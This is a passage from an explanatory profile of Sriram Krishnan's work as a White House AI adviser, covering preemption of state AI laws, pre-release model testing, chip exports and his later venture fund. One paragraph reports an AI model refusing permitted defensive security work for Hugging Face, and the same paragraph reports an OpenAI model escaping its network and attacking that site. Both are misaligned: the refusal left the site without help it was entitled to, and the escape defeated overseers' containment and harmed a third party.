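2. The Commerce Department decides whether to put it on a list of burdensome state AI laws.
3. A new task force at the Justice Department can ask a court to strike it down, for example on the ground that it unconstitutionally regulates business in other states.
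4. While the case goes on, the state may lose access to some federal money for broadband.

The state may win in court, but its legislature might still weaken the law to keep the money. Trump also asked Sacks and Kratsios to draft a bill for Congress, which does have the power to override state laws.

Like any executive order, this one carries only the president's signature, so the evidence for Krishnan's involvement comes from the signing ceremony and later reporting. A photograph in NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role* (2026) shows Trump handing him a pen after signing, while Lutnick and Senator Ted Cruz look on. Presidents give these pens to allies and guests as well as to people who worked on a measure, so the pen alone is weak evidence that he worked on the order. Trump also said that things on AI would not function well without Krishnan, but that praise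 doesn't show which parts of the order, if any, Krishnan wrote.

The best evidence of Krishnan's work on preemption comes from Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). According to the article, Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, had worked alongside Sacks and Krishnan to influence AI policy in Congress and push for preemption. Preemption was therefore a continuing part of Krishnan's job, whatever he contributed to the order itself.

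In March 2026, officials told Axios that Krishnan was taking a position at the National Economic Council to focus on AI, according to the summary in Ben's Bites' *Inside David Sacks' new role shaping Trump's AI agenda*. The council coordinates economic policy between the White House and departments such as the Treasury and Commerce. Sacks gave up his post as czar the same month and moved to the president's council of science advisers, which may have given Krishnan more influence or left him without his main ally. Reports of Krishnan's departure in June still used his original title.

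The White House also published the National AI Policy Framework in March 2026, which recommends that Congress adopt a single national approach to AI. It calls for overriding state laws that burden AI development, while leaving states some room to act, including on child safety. The recommendations have no legal force of their own. Krishnan was involved in the efforts to create a national framework, according to *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026), a Reuters report in South China Morning Post. The report doesn't specify his part, and Trump had formally assigned the drafting to Sacks and Kratsios.

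### Testing models before release

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. The administration had spent a year removing rules, but senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, now wanted to know what such models could do before the public got them.

In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI each accepted an early-access agreement, which lets the government test a company's AI models before their public release. The government has 30 days to assess a model's abilities and security risks. If it finds that a model can break into a common type of server, for example, there is time to warn the people who run those servers and for the company to add safeguards. The Action Plan had already recommended this kind of testing, in partnership with developers.

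Krishnan helped broker the agreements, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. The article doesn't explain what he did or how its writer knows, so the claim is less well supported than Axios's account of his work on preemption. It is still plausible, because he knew the industry well and persuading companies to make voluntary agreements is much like what he had been doing for most of his career.

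On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order with a voluntary framework for handling cybersecurity threats from AI. The order did not make tests compulsory.

### Departure and a new fund

Krishnan announced on 6 June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month, and left on 30 June. He called the job "the privilege of a lifetime" and wrote that, after a break, he would help tackle "some of the large challenges facing America on AI". He gave no reason for leaving. 金融界 attributes his decision to the trouble the administration's light-touch approach ran into after Mythos. This may be right, but the only evidence for it is the timing, and he was one of many officials who left for technology or investment firms before the November elections.

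At first, reporters expected Krishnan to stay in policy. The Next Web reported that he was starting an AI policy institution, and *Sriram Krishnan's next move fuels AI speculation* (Mullick, 2026) described reports of a new role shaping AI policy. According to News Times' *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role* (2026), Sacks said that Krishnan would continue to advise the White House from outside. Axios reported that Baasch took over much of Sacks and Krishnan's work inside the White House.

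In October, The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Krishnan was trying to raise about $500 million for a venture fund. The fund would invest in AI companies at the growth stage or later, which already have a product and customers and need money to expand.

金融界 published a longer account, which appears to draw on the same reporting. It said Krishnan would be the fund's only general partner, so no equal could overrule him, unlike at Andreessen Horowitz. He would focus on American companies in national security and cybersecurity, and look for ones that could work closely with the government, as aerospace companies do with NASA. Possible investors included university endowments and other institutions. He had considered starting his own fund before he joined the administration.

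One of the unnamed sources, who praised Krishnan's mix of experience in business, investing and policy, was considering investing in the fund and so had an interest in its success. The sum is large for a first fund but small for the companies Krishnan wants to back. At $25 million each, he could make about 20 investments before fees, and he would be competing with firms that can spend many times that on one company.

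The fund was still in preparation in October. Krishnan had not set a date for its launch or its first closing, when a fund has enough commitments from investors to begin work, although one source expected it to start investing by the end of 2026. News outlets had not reported a launch by early December.

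## His public statements on AI policy and the criticism of them

In interviews and speeches as a White House adviser, Krishnan argued that the United States was in a race with China over AI and would win if most of the world used American chips and models. Most of his policies followed from this: building data centres and power plants quickly, selling American technology to allies, avoiding regulating companies, and stopping the fifty states from each writing their own rules.

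These statements are good evidence of the case he made in public, but weaker evidence of what he believed or advised in private, because officials usually defend their government's policy whether or not they chose it. He gave his fullest account on 28 July 2026, four weeks after leaving the White House, in *Inside White House AI Policy*, an episode of the podcast *Law, disrupted*. By then he spoke only for himself, though he kept saying "we" about the administration. The interview was friendly, and the host, John Quinn, mentioned that his law firm represents Andreessen Horowitz.

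### Winning by market share

At a Politico summit on 16 September 2025, Krishnan called AI "an existential race with China", according to a Politico article by Adragna and Chatterjee (2025) that a blog reposted as *Looks stupid*. He said the government's approach to technology companies should mostly be to "let them cook", quoting Sacks. He also compared AI to the internet in the 1990s and warned that heavy rules could stifle it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). Asked about job losses, he said only that the administration would put the American worker "at the heart" of everything it did.

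Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* describes an interview that week in which he also defined winning: "The metric is market share". Sacks had given much the same definition in June, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

Krishnan had explained his reasoning in May, in an interview on Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Slams US Chip Rules, Trump's AI Advisor Discusses Action Plan* (2025). He said Silicon Valley's history shows that the companies with the biggest ecosystems win. If a Saudi company buys Nvidia chips, its engineers learn Nvidia's software and write their programs for it. Moving to Huawei would mean retraining the engineers and rewriting the programs, so the next order probably goes to Nvidia too, and the revenue helps pay for Nvidia's next chip. Krishnan wanted the Gulf states "locked in" to American technology for decades, and he said they would look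 elsewhere if America refused to sell to them.

He suggested measuring market share by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Axios noted that this would be hard to do, especially for Chinese systems. Even with perfect figures, America's share would depend on whether chips, cloud services or models were being measured. If a Brazilian bank runs a DeepSeek model on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre, the chips and the cloud service are American but the model is Chinese.

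Market share also doesn't measure security directly. China could have few foreign customers and still build a model that can be used to hack American power stations. The best reply is that a country whose technology others depend on gains money for research and some influence over how they use it. This is a fair argument for selling to allies but a much weaker one for selling to China.

Krishnan became less confident in America's lead. In September 2025 he had spoken of "an insurmountable lead" if America built enough. In July 2026 he said the lead was small, because developers could make open-weight models that came very close to the best closed ones. He thought the American open-weight models were near the Chinese ones but probably not ahead. He considered this important because many companies want a cheap model they can control and adapt. In November 2026, The Record reported in *US companies'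 use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese models, which meant that America was losing ground at home by Krishnan's own measure.

### Selling chips to China

Shortly before the May 2025 interview, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the limits on selling chips to China a failure. In the interview, Krishnan agreed with Huang about other countries, but said there was still "bipartisan and broad concern" about what would happen to advanced chips inside China, as TTNews' *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China* also reported. The chips are dual-use, meaning that both hospitals and armies can use them.

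In April, the administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. It reversed this in July, and by September Krishnan was defending the sales. He said America was selling China only small numbers of older chips, while Musk alone planned to have a million of Nvidia's newest. He also argued that each sale kept money from Huawei and slowed its progress. His public position had changed along with the policy, which makes it hard to tell what he had advised.

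Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objected at the same Axios event. He said selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country" because chips might be the only advantage America still had, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

David Feith, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council, made a more detailed case to a Senate committee in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) accepted that American technology should dominate world markets. But he argued that chips sold to China could help Chinese companies train better models and build stronger cloud services, then sell both to other countries, so America would lose market share in everything that runs on chips even as it gained share in chips themselves.

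Feith's figures also weaken the argument about Huawei's revenue. He cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales take little revenue from it and give China more computing power. Krishnan's argument works only if Nvidia's Chinese customers would otherwise have bought from Huawei and Huawei could have supplied them.

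The Chinese government may have shared Krishnan's view, since it told its technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying Nvidia chips. That December, the Trump administration approved sales of a better chip, the H200, but none had reached China by April 2026. Feith suggested that Beijing might want to force Chinese labs to rely on Huawei. He also thought some buyers might be waiting for Nvidia's newest chips, or already getting better ones by smuggling them or renting them abroad.

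Paul Triolo, interviewed by the newsletter aiproem, makes a longer-term argument that supports Krishnan's side. He argues that export controls have pushed China into a broad effort to build its own system of chips, memory, software and cloud services. Feith answers that China wanted self-reliance long before the controls, and came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable controls on those products. Feith's argument is probably stronger for the next few years, while Huawei's output is so small, but neither man can be confident about the 2030s.

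Axios pointed out that it was also inconsistent for the government to take 15% of the revenue from these sales, because if extra money helps Huawei build faster, it would help Nvidia too.

Enforcement was another weak point. Krishnan said that DeepSeek's success showed the Biden administration's controls had failed, and that the Gulf deals would prevent both smuggling and illicit remote use. But according to Feith, Chinese companies elsewhere could still rent American chips in foreign data centres. And after the Trump administration stopped enforcing Biden's chip export rule in May 2025, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could apparently buy the newest chips outright. Officials clarified a year later that such purchases needed a licence. A rule covering remote use took effect in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU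 Remote Access*.

### Fifty sets of rules

At the Politico summit, Krishnan said, "We don't want California to set the rules for AI across the country". Companies rarely build a separate model for each state, so the rules of the strictest large state can in practice determine what everyone gets. He made the same complaint about Europe. He could not use Meta's Muse Spark model while travelling there in the summer of 2026 because, he said, Meta had found a European launch too complicated.

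Some of Krishnan's claims about state AI laws were exaggerated. The day after Trump signed the December 2025 order against such laws, Krishnan told CNBC that companies faced more than 1,000 state regulations already in force, according to New India Abroad's *White House will work with Congress on single framework for AI*. The commonly cited figure of 1,000 refers to bills that state legislators introduced, most of which never became law.

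He also said that California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made open-source models effectively illegal by exposing chief executives to criminal liability. The final bill relied on civil penalties and applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its opponents reasonably worried that developers might not dare to publish a model if they could be liable for what strangers did with it, but that risk fell far short of a ban.

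In September 2025, California passed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, argued that the public and experts could then judge the protocols, and said it would make a "good national standard", according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026).

Preempting state laws without a federal replacement would leave a gap. If a court struck down California's law, no federal statute would require the same companies to publish anything. Frazier, defending preemption, argued in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee that Congress's failure to act on a national issue does not invite the states to act. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make a similar case for Andreessen Horowitz in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They rely on a constitutional doctrine that stops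 states from placing excessive burdens on interstate trade. They would still let states police harmful uses of AI within their borders.

The doctrine is narrower than this suggests. In 2023 the Supreme Court let a California pork law stand even though farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The practical objection is also strong. As Quinn reminded Krishnan, Congress has failed for years to pass even a national privacy law.

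Krishnan answered that, while it worked with Congress, the administration would protect "four Cs": creators, communities near data centres, children, and users who might face censorship or bias. None of these covers the catastrophic accidents or attacks that California's law is meant to prevent. In late July 2026 he was "very hopeful" about a national law, but Congress had not yet passed one. Six months after Trump's order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

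### "Doomerism" and dangerous models

Krishnan saw some role for government in AI. In September 2025 he accepted that it should oversee testing standards and keep sensitive equipment, such as advanced cooling systems, from adversaries. In July 2026 he described the Action Plan as "incredibly cognizant" of new risks, and he thought more innovation was the best way to handle them.

It is easy to see how more innovation might help against hacking, since a model that finds security holes also helps defenders close them. Krishnan therefore wanted the government to see the most capable models a few days before "the people who wish us harm". It is less clear how more innovation would help if the model itself were the adversary.

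He has said very little in public about that danger, which researchers call loss of control, or about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He came closest when discussing a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its network and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models. He called it perhaps one of the first cases of a model escaping containment, but did not discuss why it had escaped or how to prevent another escape. He instead drew a lesson about competition. He said that the leading closed models had refused to help Hugging Face defend itself because the work looked like hacking, and that a Chinese open-weight model had done the job, though he would have preferred an American one.

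After OpenAI's disappointing launch of GPT-5 in 2025, Krishnan posted that the notion of "imminent AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". The blogger Zvi replied in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025) that this was reasonable if "imminent" meant within a year, but that one incremental model couldn't rule out AGI within several years. GPT-5 was a large improvement on GPT-4 and roughly in line with earlier progress.

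According to Marcus in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Krishnan was irritated later that year when a co-creator of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027, pushed the date back. But in November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. By July, Krishnan himself was saying that models would improve faster and faster and that the next 18 months to two years would be critical.

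At the AI summit in India in February 2026, he urged the European Union to be "less focused on doomerism" and more focused on innovation, according to the Revolving Door Project. He was criticizing the EU's AI Act, which puts stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's top technology official, said at the same summit that governments couldn't ignore safety, according to NDTV's *Safety, Security Of Society Can't Be Ignored* (2026).

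Krishnan's position also drew criticism in India. He said he wanted the country to use the American stack, and Pawan Khera, an opposition politician, complained of "American AI infrastructure, Indian data", NewsX (2026) reported.

He also distrusted international regulators, who he feared would not act in America's interests. He preferred a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for the leading companies to set standards together, and compared it to Hollywood's film-rating system. The comparison has limits, since a misrated film may upset its viewers, but a model that helps hackers can hurt people who have never used it.

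### "There will not be an FDA for AI"

In a Financial Times interview of 3 July 2026, Krishnan said an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was "never, never going to happen under President Trump". The FDA decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States, and Krishnan said an equivalent for AI would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out". PYMNTS quoted these remarks in *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*.

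When Quinn asked whether the government might block a future release, Krishnan called the question "a bit of a moot discussion", saying that the companies and the government wanted the same thing. This was a weak answer, because weeks earlier the government had made Anthropic withdraw the latest version of Mythos and had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

He also supported his case with an incorrect example, telling Quinn that America had not approved a nuclear reactor for more than thirty years before this administration. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and both now produce electricity. His broader complaint that approval can be slow and expensive is fair.

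The government has since asked for more. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?*. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

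Krishnan's forecast has so far been literally correct, since the accord is voluntary and creates no agency that must license each model. An auditor who checks a company's controls is closer to an accountant than to a drug regulator. But he was also predicting light-touch regulation, and that prediction looks less accurate. Companies will now need people to deal with auditors and standards, and they know that the government has stopped releases before. In one respect this could be harder on them than an FDA, which publishes its procedures and lets companies appeal.

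Virkkunen argued in September that America was ending up with many of the same guardrails as Europe, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). America and Europe still differ on whether the law should require those guardrails.

### Ties to the industry

The Revolving Door Project's August 2026 profile of Krishnan discusses his policies alongside his career. While he was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, its founders each gave $2.5 million to a group supporting Trump and $12.5 million to a political fund for the crypto industry. The firm also lobbied Congress on technology and AI. Krishnan then joined the government and worked for lighter regulation. The profile adds that the American delegation to the 2025 Paris summit included Krishnan but nobody from the government's AI Safety Institute.

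His views matched his former firm's. Perault and Ramaswamy published their case against broad state AI laws, using California and New York as examples, two weeks before Krishnan criticised California at the Politico summit. But Sacks and many Republicans held the same view, and Krishnan may have held it long before he took the job. The profile does not identify a decision that he changed to benefit the firm, and the founders, not Krishnan, made the donations.

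The White House treated his background as a qualification. Its spokesman Kush Desai said that Krishnan had left an "immensely successful private sector career" and become a "critical asset", according to ThePrint. An official who has worked on a cloud service and chosen investments can tell when a company is exaggerating what a rule would cost, but he may also accept the company's arguments too readily.

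Whether Krishnan had a legal conflict of interest depends on what he owned. Venture capital partners often keep a share of the profits from earlier investments after they leave, and federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The profile cites no financial disclosure, ethics agreement or waiver for Krishnan, so it doesn't establish whether he had a conflict. The waivers Sacks received concerned his own holdings, not Krishnan's.
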